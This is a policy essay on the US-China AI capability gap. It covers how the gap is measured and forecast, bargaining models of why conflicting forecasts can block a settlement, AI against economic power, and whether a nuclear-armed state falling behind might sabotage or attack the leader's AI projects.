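Delaying a settlement on AI helps the United States only if its lead will grow, and helps China only if that lead will shrink. Even if the two governments agreed on the size of the gap today, they could fail to reach a deal because each expects its own position to improve. They may not agree on today's gap either, since 2026 estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones range from a few weeks to a year.

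### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into one index. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model was last at the level of the best Chinese model so far. Between 2023 and December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. At the end of that period no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025.

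A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. Estimates made just after a Chinese release therefore show the smallest gap. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world soon after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, with models as the students. The chance that a model solves a task is

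1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − h)</sup>),

where a is the model's ability and h is the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values of a and h that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

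The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only about two months old. On one public mathematics test it scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Companies can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, which can inflate the scores. Private tests are less vulnerable to this, but outsiders cannot check them.

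Two careful methods can also give different results for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American one from six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts it only 3.4 months behind, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The gap also varies with the task. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best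 American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

Some analysts report the gap as a difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 2.7 per cent from March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Bloomberg's estimate was still much higher than Stanford's in March, so the two evidently measure different things. If a test is easy enough for every good model to do well, the gap looks small whatever its real size.

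A change in the test can also look like a change in the gap. In April 2026 the best Chinese models scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By early December the scores were 47 and 65. But the company had revised its index in late October, adding real software projects, research tasks and more private questions. In *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American models are ahead again"), the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes that one Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi considers the new version better because it tests whether a model can do long and difficult work on its own. If that is right, the gap was already wider than the old index showed, and the new scores are only weak evidence that it is growing.

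These comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have built but not released. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimates the gap at less than two months when measured by release dates. But Anthropic was using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, two months before it gave a few institutions access. The comment estimates that the gap is about six months when this internal use is counted. Governments bargaining over future power need to know about such models, but they can only guess at what a rival's companies have built.

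### Why the gap may widen

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, and Washington has been closing the routes by which Chinese companies rent or smuggle it. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be only slightly more than CAISI estimated in the spring.

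A much larger change could come from AI that speeds up AI research. If better models help a laboratory build better ones, the leader may pull away. It is hard to measure how much this is already happening. In May 2026, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people judge such effects badly.

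METR later returned to the question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The AI gap depends on how much more American laboratories gain from such help than Chinese ones do, which a study of one American company cannot show.

A speed-up of this kind can be hard to see in a gap measured in months. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory is eight months behind an American one and that both progress at the same speed until AI doubles the American laboratory's speed but not the Chinese one's. A year later, the American laboratory has made two years of progress at the old speed, and its lead in ability has grown from eight months of such progress to 20. But the American laboratory was at the Chinese laboratory's current level ten months earlier, so Epoch's method would show the lag rising only from eight months to ten.

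If the Chinese laboratory gets the same speed-up at the same level of ability as the American one did, the lag stays at eight months permanently, but the difference in ability still doubles, to 16 months' worth of progress at the old speed. An American official who compares what the models can do may then correctly conclude that the lead is growing, while a Chinese official who measures the lag in months correctly concludes that it is not.

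### Why the gap may narrow

Many people have wrongly expected the gap to stay wide before. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that when Washington first restricted chip exports in 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. By early 2025 the lead had shrunk to months, and after the release of Kimi K3 it seemed to be down to weeks.

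Copying is usually cheaper than inventing. A follower already knows what is possible, and it can train its models on the answers of the leader's models, which is called distillation. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking. If so, copying narrows the gap on common tests more than the gap in ability. Copying also depends on access to the leader's models, which American companies are trying to restrict, and it cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

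Chinese laboratories have also become very efficient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Brundage and Werner add that computing power brings diminishing returns, since ten times as much compute improves a model much less than tenfold. The American lead in AI may therefore be smaller than the American advantage in chips. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly Chinese chip factories can expand.

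Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, so Chinese companies can build on one another's work. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. A setback at one Chinese company would not hold the country back for long. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. This suggests that the Chinese lag had fallen below its earlier average of seven months, although Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

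The historical record supports the view that the gap will narrow or hold steady. But it may be a poor guide if AI starts to speed up research much more at American companies than at Chinese ones, so a careful forecaster could conclude either that the gap will widen or that it won't.

### What each side expects

American opinion changed sharply within a year. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had cast doubt on the lead of six to 12 months in which policymakers had taken comfort. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University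 called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that China was three to 12 months behind and catching up fast.

The Trump administration sounded more confident. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the hacking results for Kimi K3 as proof that the United States still led.

Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Another Tsinghua professor, Tang Jie, said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and the basic design of models. Qi, writing in December,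 suspects that release dates alone don't explain the renewed American lead, because self-improving AI may have changed the nature of the competition.

So experts do not divide neatly by country, and nobody outside the two governments knows which experts their leaders believe. But if American leaders believe those who expect the gap to widen and Chinese leaders believe those who expect it to close, the two sides will disagree about what a fair deal is.

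### How conflicting forecasts block a deal

In the two-period model, the United States and China divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The status quo splits it evenly, and both accept that this reflects their strength today. The United States expects its AI to pull ahead, so it expects that waiting will get it 0.5 now and 0.8 later, or 1.3 in total. China expects the gap to stay small enough for it to get 0.5 in both periods, or 1.0 in total.

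Neither will sign a lasting settlement that gives it less than it expects from waiting. Together they want 2.3, but the two prizes are worth only 2. A deal is possible only if it saves the two sides a total of more than 0.3, for example by lowering the risk of war or of an AI disaster, or by sparing them the expense of a race. If each expects to lose 0.1 by racing, the United States will accept 1.2 and China 0.9, which adds up to 2.1, more than the prizes are worth. If each expects to lose 0.2, they will accept 1.1 and 0.8, which adds up to 1.9 and leaves 0.1 to divide between them.

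In the earlier example of private information, the two sides disagreed about who would win a war fought today. Here they agree about that but disagree about how the gap will change, so perfectly measuring the present gap would not help them. They would fail to reach a settlement even if one forecast were exactly right, because the other side would still be acting on the wrong one.

The table shows the least that each side would accept under different forecasts if a deal saved nothing.

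| Forecasts | United States | China | Sum | What a deal must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | More than 0.3 |
| Both expect the United States to pull ahead | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | Any amount |
| Both expect an even balance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Any amount |
| Each fears that the other is right | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | Nothing |

If China came to share the American forecast, it would expect 0.5 now and only 0.2 later, which is less than it had hoped for. If racing reduced each side's total by 0.05, China would accept any total above 0.65 and the United States any total above 1.25, so both would accept a settlement that gave China 0.35 in each period. A shared forecast therefore removes this obstacle, even if the forecast is bad for China, but it doesn't remove the others. If China expected to fall behind, it would have more reason to act before that happened,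 and it would still have to judge whether the United States would keep its word.

The last row describes two pessimistic governments, which could settle even if a deal saved nothing. A settlement is harder to reach when both are optimistic. News that shifts both forecasts toward the same country may change little. Suppose that Kimi K3 lowered the later share that the United States expects from 0.8 to 0.7 and raised the share that China expects from 0.5 to 0.6. The sum of their claims would still be 2.3. The news would make a settlement easier only if it lowered the United States' expected share by more than it raised China's.

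### Why each side may misstate its forecast

The two governments may not resolve this disagreement by explaining their expectations to each other, because each gains if the other accepts its view. If China believed that the gap would widen, it would settle for 0.7 instead of 1.0, which benefits the United States. If the United States believed that the gap would close, it would settle for 1.0 instead of 1.3, which benefits China. Each government would make its claim whether or not it believed it, so the other has reason to ignore the claim.

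Other audiences give both sides reasons to say the opposite. An American official who wants tighter export controls can point to how close China is. A Chinese government that looks too successful may provoke new restrictions, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the progress of Chinese models prompted new threats from the Trump administration. Chinese companies, however, want customers and investors to think they have caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, on 19 of them. With so many conflicting motives, a listener can't tell which way to correct for a speaker's interests.

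Proof would be more convincing than talk, but it may give away the advantage it is meant to prove. An American laboratory that showed how it uses AI to speed up its research, for example, might teach its rivals to do the same. Japan faced a similar difficulty with Russia in 1904. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights proves how good that model is, but not how good its next one will be.

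### Shared measurement

The two governments could start by agreeing on how to measure the gap. Britain and the United States already test models together, as they did with Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* compares countries using the same kind of statistical method as CAISI to combine results from different tests. A joint Chinese and American programme could apply this method to private tests that both sides had approved.

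The programme would be lopsided unless it covered unreleased models. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, but Chinese testers cannot do that with the best American models, which are closed. American companies would have to let testers in, and would worry about what else the testers might learn. Brundage and Werner suggest verifying the two countries' commitments by tracking their use of computing power. Their template is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked on ways to check nuclear treaties. Tracking compute would give some indication of a laboratory's future capabilities as well as its present ones, since it needs compute to train its next model.

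Repeated measurements of the gap can gradually discredit a wrong forecast, though measuring today's gap does not settle a dispute about its future size. How quickly the forecast is discredited depends on what the two sides measure. In the example where AI doubles the American laboratory's speed, the difference in ability grows within half a year from eight months of progress at the old speed to 14 months. The lag in calendar time stays the same for the first eight months, because the Chinese laboratory is still reaching levels that the American one passed before it sped up. Officials who tracked only that lag could keep disagreeing for most of a year.

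### Terms that adjust

The terms of a settlement could also depend on whether the gap widens. Suppose the two sides split the first prize evenly and agree that the United States will get 0.8 of the second if the gap widens and 0.5 if it does not. The United States expects a total of 1.3 and China expects 1.0, the same totals they expect from waiting. The shares add up to 1 in each period whether or not the gap widens, so the two sides are never promised more than the whole prize. The two governments have in effect made a bet that each expects to win. Any saving, however small, now makes signing worthwhile.

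Such a deal is also easier to keep than one with fixed terms. If the United States pulls ahead, the agreement already gives it what its new strength would let it demand, so it has less reason to break the agreement.

The weakness is that every test result could change how much each side gets. Suppose the American share is 0.5 for a gap of eight months and rises by 0.03 for each further month, up to 0.8 at 18 months. The two estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by 2.6 months, and a disagreement of that size over how to measure the gap would shift about 0.08 of the prize. The two sides would therefore fight over the choice of tests as hard as they now fight over the terms. China could train its models for the agreed tests, and the United States could rush its unreleased models into testing.

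Worse, these terms reward racing. If each extra month of lead is worth 0.03 to the United States, it will spend up to that much to gain a month, and China will spend as much to prevent that. This defeats the purpose of an agreement to slow development. The two governments could instead tie obligations to what a model can do, whoever builds it. For example, any developer whose model could break into well-defended networks might have to delay releasing it. Neither government would then need to forecast the gap, although the one that expected to reach the threshold first would see the rule as a burden on itself.

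### Short agreements

The two sides could avoid the dispute by settling only the first period, about which they agree. Each expects 0.5, so their claims add up to 1 and any saving makes a deal possible. They would bargain again in the second period, when they would know whose forecast was right.

This works as long as the agreement does not affect the balance in the second period. A deal to share test methods or report accidents probably would not. A pause in training might, if it stopped the American lead from growing. The United States would then expect 0.5 in the second period rather than 0.8, and would want another 0.3 in the first to make up for it. That brings back the disagreement, because China does not believe the United States would lose anything by pausing. If the pause only delayed the American gains by a few months, the United States would want a smaller concession, and a government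 that feared an accident might grant it.

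## When each side is rising in a different kind of power

A forecast of the AI gap shows which country is gaining in AI, but a government's bargaining power also depends on its country's other strengths. In the bargaining models, power is a single number, the chance of winning, and only one state is rising. If the United States gains in AI while China gains in industry, energy or total output, each government could believe, with good evidence, that its own country is the rising state.

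### How much AI has to count

Suppose that the American share of the two countries' AI power will go from 0.6 to 0.8, while its share of their economic power will fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If AI makes up a fraction w of bargaining power and the economy makes up the rest, the overall American share is

0.6w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.1w

today and

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

later. The United States rises if w is above one third and declines if it is below.

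| Weight of AI | American share now | American share later | Rising state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.52 | 0.48 | China |
| A third | 0.53 | 0.53 | Neither |
| A half | 0.55 | 0.60 | United States |

The two governments could agree on every test score and production figure and still disagree about w, the weight of AI. Better measurement would not settle the disagreement, because the weight depends on what the next dispute is about. AI might count for a lot in an exchange of cyberattacks and for less in a long war that uses up ships and shells.

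If each government thinks its own strength matters more, both may wait. Suppose the United States thinks AI counts for half of power, China thinks it counts for a fifth, and each expects a share of the prize equal to its share of power. Over two periods, the United States expects 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 and China expects 0.48 + 0.52 = 1.00. Together they expect 2.15 from a prize worth 2, so a lasting settlement has to save the two sides more than 0.15.

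If each side gives more weight to the other's kind of power than to its own, both may fear that their positions will weaken with time. With the two weights swapped, the United States expects 0.52 + 0.48 = 1.00 and China expects 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. Terms that satisfy both are easy to find, since these expectations add up to 1.85 and the prizes are worth 2. But if neither believes that the other will keep to those terms, both have a motive to act soon.

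When each side is rising in a different kind of power, the overall shift is smaller. Under Powell's condition for very patient states, if AI were all that mattered, the United States would gain 20 percentage points, and war would be certain if it destroyed less than about 17 per cent of future benefits. If AI counts for half, the United States gains only five points, and war is certain only if it would destroy less than about 5 per cent. Two countries that are rising in different fields may therefore find it harder to settle but have less reason to fight.

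The two countries could also exchange concessions, with each seeking protection in the field where it is about to lose ground. Suppose that in the second period there is one prize worth 1 in AI and another worth 1 in trade. Without a deal, the United States will get 0.8 of the AI prize and 0.4 of the trade prize, or 1.2 in total. The two governments could agree now that the United States will get 0.7 in AI and 0.5 in trade instead. The totals stay the same, but neither country loses as badly in its weaker field. If the United States later took the extra 0.1 in AI, China could take back 0.1 in trade, so neither would gain by breaking the deal. This works only while the two fields stay separate. If American AI also gave the United States the upper hand in trade, China could no longer take back the 0.1 there.

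### Factories, electricity and growth

China produces about 28 per cent of the world's manufacturing value added (the value that factories add to their materials), more than three times its share in 2004. Over the same period the American share fell from 22 to about 17 per cent, according to World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). ITIF (2025), an American technology policy institute, cites a United Nations projection that the American share will be 11 per cent by 2030. That would be a very fast fall, so the two sources may measure output differently. Beijing wants to keep its advantage. The Communist Party's proposals for 2026–2030 call for "maintaining a reasonable share of manufacturing" but set no target (The Star, *Factories first*, 2025).

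China also generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the American total. Data centres need electricity, as factories do, so this could help China in AI too if it can get enough chips.

China's economy grew by 4.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to official figures (Li 2026, *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year*). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). In July, the IMF forecast that China's economy would grow by 4.1 per cent in 2027, according to the financial news service Newsquawk.

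If China's economy kept growing at 4.1 per cent a year and America's at 2.3 per cent, China's output would gain about 19 per cent on America's in ten years. The American share of the two countries' economic power would take about 23 years to fall from 0.5 to 0.4. AI could shift the balance much sooner. If the American share of AI power rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in two years, its economic share would fall by less than 0.01, and the United States would gain overall as long as AI made up more than about 4 per cent of total power. The United States could then rise for two years and decline for the next twenty. If the American government looked two years ahead and the Chinese government looked twenty years ahead, both could decide to wait, even if they agreed on how much AI counts.

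### Kahl's different races

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argues that the two countries are running different races. Kahl and Mitre describe five in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Four are races to build the best models, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with it. The fifth is a race to cut corners on safety, which they think both countries should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in building models but is in a much more precarious position in the others.

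In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Kahl predicts an "asymmetric" bipolarity. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, so the United States would keep providing the most advanced AI services. China would put slightly weaker but cheaper AI into machines, factories and infrastructure, and sell it around the world. A lead in one of these areas does not automatically carry over to another.

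Kahl's reason is that factories still have to make whatever AI models design, such as a new missile or drug. In Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, he says that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000.

The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Brookings concludes that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered, but that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption. The Lowy Institute quotes a sceptic of decisive AI advantages who thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

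Kahl's argument describes the present well and is a good reason not to treat the AI gap as the whole balance of power. It is less reliable as a forecast, because it depends on the assumption that a lead in AI models will not help the United States catch up in manufacturing. AI might help if it could design robots and run production lines.

### Whether AI would settle the economic contest too

Forecasts of how much AI will raise output differ widely. In an IMF scenario where AI investment pays off unusually well, output in 2029 is 0.6 per cent above the main forecast for the world and 0.7 per cent above it for China, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a summary of the fund's October outlook in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报. Gains of that size would hardly change the relative size of the US and Chinese economies.

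By contrast, simulations by RAND, an American research institute, suggest that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If the United States alone gained that much, it would grow by about 6 per cent a year and pull away from China. If both countries gained that much, the difference between their growth rates would stay the same.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case. Today a large economy does not grow faster just because it is large. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. A simple formula for this is

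Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t),

where Y<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k sets the pace. With k at 0.05, a country that starts at 1.5 reaches 6 after ten years and 15 after twelve. One that starts at 1 reaches only 2 and then 2.5. The larger economy's advantage grows from one and a half times to six times.

This calculation leaves out trade and copying. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so a leader would need a bloc that produces more than half of the world's output, as the United States and its allies already do. Copying is a bigger obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might direct German workers in German factories, and the robots they built would stay in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else only with a determined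 effort to stop technology from spreading.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower, where the gaps between them in technology, use of AI and hardware reinforce one another. The leader has a head start of between three months and two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower eventually catches up. In 39 to 62 per cent of the runs, the leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's by year 20, with the percentage depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusts.

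These percentages depend on the study's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma draws the annual rate at which a technology lead grows or fades from a uniform range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs assume that the lead grows on its own. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. The study therefore supports the conditional claim that the leader can also win the economic contest if better AI speeds up its research by more than copying helps the follower.

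A follower that believed this would want to act early. Sytsma also simulates a policy that denies the leader compute and hardware once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the policy prevents a hundredfold gap in only 6 per cent of the cases where the technology lead reinforces itself, compared with 68 per cent of the other cases.

If one kind of power determines the other, the weight of AI in total power, w, no longer affects which side rises. If American AI raised the American economic share to 0.6, when it would otherwise have fallen to 0.4, the United States would rise whatever the value of w. If China instead used its industry to build enough chips and power stations to cut the American share of AI power to 0.5, the United States would decline by 0.1 whatever the value of w.

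### China as a peaking power

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley doubt that China's economic rise will continue. In *Danger Zone* (2022) they argue that a great power is most dangerous when it has risen fast and its growth then stalls while rivals join forces against it. Such a state is strong enough to take risks and has little hope that waiting will help. They cite Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 as examples, and expect China to be most dangerous in the 2020s. If the United States were also pulling ahead in AI, China's relative power would be declining in both the economy and AI, and it would have a stronger motive for preventive war.

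Some of the economic evidence supports them. In April 2026 the IMF expected slower growth in China because of a long housing slump, a shrinking workforce, falling returns on investment and weaker productivity growth, according to The Star's *IMF cuts China 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.4%* (2026). Li reports that investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery fell by 7.2 per cent in the first nine months of the year.

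But China's growth can slow without China declining relative to the United States. The IMF still expects China to grow faster than the United States in 2027. In July it raised its 2026 forecast for China, citing a surge in exports and high-tech manufacturing (Robinson 2026). Robots may also replace some of the missing workers. Kahl thinks Beijing is more comfortable with automation than Washington because China's population is ageing.

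The historical cases are also less similar than they look. German generals in 1914 feared Russia's railways and army rather than a slowdown at home, and Japan's leaders in 1941 feared running out of oil. Brands and Beckley can reply that leaders act on what they expect, and Chinese leaders may expect their best years to end soon even while output is rising. That is possible, but we can't infer it from the growth figures alone.

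AI could create such a fear even if the economy does not. Prasad and Welch warn in *AI Race* that if Chinese leaders believed they had caught up with the United States only temporarily, they might move against Taiwan before the chance disappeared. *AI Race* concludes that the United States should extend its lead in AI. But trying to do so could itself convince Beijing that its position is about to get worse.

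### Trade barriers that prevent a trade war

The trade-barrier model in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* shows how large a barrier a rising power must keep to avoid a preventive trade war. A rising state R and a declining state D share a market worth 1 in every period, forever. R has a trade barrier that reduces the market's value to h, and only R can remove it. The winner of a trade war takes the whole market for good, but the war makes the barrier permanent.

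Suppose each period is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, a trade war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and D's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 50 per cent after the first period. If R removes the barrier at once, a trade war is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to D. Peace is worth at most 1 in the first period and 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 1) = 3.6 after that, or 4.6 in total, so D starts the war.

If R keeps a barrier that reduces the market's value to 0.8, a trade war is worth only 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 3.8 to D. If there is peace, R will remove the barrier in the second period, when its rise is complete and D no longer has a reason to fight. D can therefore get up to 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4 from peace, more than it would get from a trade war, so it accepts peace. R ends with 6, twice what it would get from a trade war over an open market.

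For a barrier of constant size, D keeps the peace if

h × [p<sub>1</sub>/(1 − δ) − 1] ≤ c(1 − δ) + δp<sub>2</sub>/(1 − δ),

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are now D's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is its cost of war. In the example, h has to be 0.92 or less, so the barrier must remove at least 8 per cent of the market's value. The result depends on D losing the chance of freer trade if it fights, though this loss does not have to be certain.

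The model's main application is to China and the United States. Between 1972 and 2001, China gained economically on the United States behind high trade barriers, and the two countries stayed on fairly good terms. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the barriers fell and trade grew rapidly. In 2018 the United States started a trade war with China.

This sequence fits the model, but *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* also gives other reasons for the earlier calm. Washington wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, power was shifting more slowly, and many Americans hoped that trade would make China democratic. Freer trade also sped up China's rise, which would have made a trade war more tempting even if the market had not grown. The history therefore cannot show how much the barriers contributed to peace.

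American gains in AI could make such a barrier unnecessary. If those gains kept D's later chance of winning a trade war at 55 per cent instead of letting it fall to 50, peace with open trade would be worth up to 5.05 to D, slightly more than the 5 it could expect from fighting.

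## Whether a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI would attack

If the United States delays a settlement until its lead in AI has grown, China, which has nuclear weapons, might attack in the meantime. Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that both governments have strong reasons to avoid it. But if Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack while those weapons still worked. Analysts disagree about whether AI could do this, but China might attack out of fear even if AI never did.

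### A shift large enough to provoke an attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They expect such a state to have an advantage like the one the Spanish conquerors had over the Aztecs. Its rivals would be in danger even if it had no hostile plans, because it might lose control of its AI. The two-period model leaves out this motive for sabotage. In the model, a believable promise of good terms would reassure the declining state, but no American promise could protect China from an AI that the Americans did not control.

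*The Manhattan Trap* names two conditions for superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to jump, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. The AI would also have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. If both conditions hold, the rival has to act before the system exists. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons and hope that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike.

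The case for such a gamble depends on how bad American dominance would be for China. Suppose that the status quo is worth 0.5 to China and nuclear war is worth −10. A limited attack may lead to nuclear war, but if it does not, it has an even chance of stopping the American project and preserving the status quo. If dominance would be worth 0 to China, the attack is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 2 per cent. If Chinese leaders consider dominance half as bad as nuclear war, or −5, the attack is worthwhile at any risk below about 35 per cent. A government therefore has little reason to attack if it expects only to lose some bargains, but it may have a strong reason if it expects to lose its independence.

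*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of attack only in three cases: its rivals don't understand the stakes, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals think they can still win. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would be so large. The third case is a problem for McGuire and Anthropic, who want the United States to widen its lead, because a wider lead could end China's hope of winning. China may believe it can catch up from eight months behind, but perhaps not from 24.

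*The Manhattan Trap* assumes without argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. It is directed at people who want the United States to race for that advantage, and it is effective against them. Someone who doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear power can reject both the case for racing and the fear that a state behind in AI would attack.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government has little to gain from starting a project aimed at dominance if it expects its rival to disable the project, first by covert interference and, as a last resort, by physical attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack similarly keeps A from arming.

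In their model, MAIM could fail if B cannot see what A is doing, because B may then attack on weak evidence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either government would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Superintelligence would probably emerge in many small steps, so there would be no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

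Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, also finds the threat hard to believe. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making peace depend on a standing threat to strike first, rather than on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

Better security around AI projects could make an attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down. But it argues that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

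Restraint may be difficult even without these problems. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between the United States and China. If they play only once, they sabotage each other, although both economies would grow more if they cooperated. A single round leaves no time for retaliation or reward, so this result is weak evidence of how two governments that expect to deal with each other for decades would act.

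### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the basic bargaining model, doubts that AI will bring a shift of this kind. He argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat the enemy's army first. Invading a nuclear state is therefore dangerous, whatever drones or other AI weapons the invader has.

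A nuclear-armed state can deter invasion even when it is far weaker by the usual measures of power. North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, yet no country can safely invade it. Nor has American superiority persuaded its government to give up its nuclear programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, forecasts that one economy will outgrow all others matter less for military security than they seem to.

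To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block nearly all of them. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

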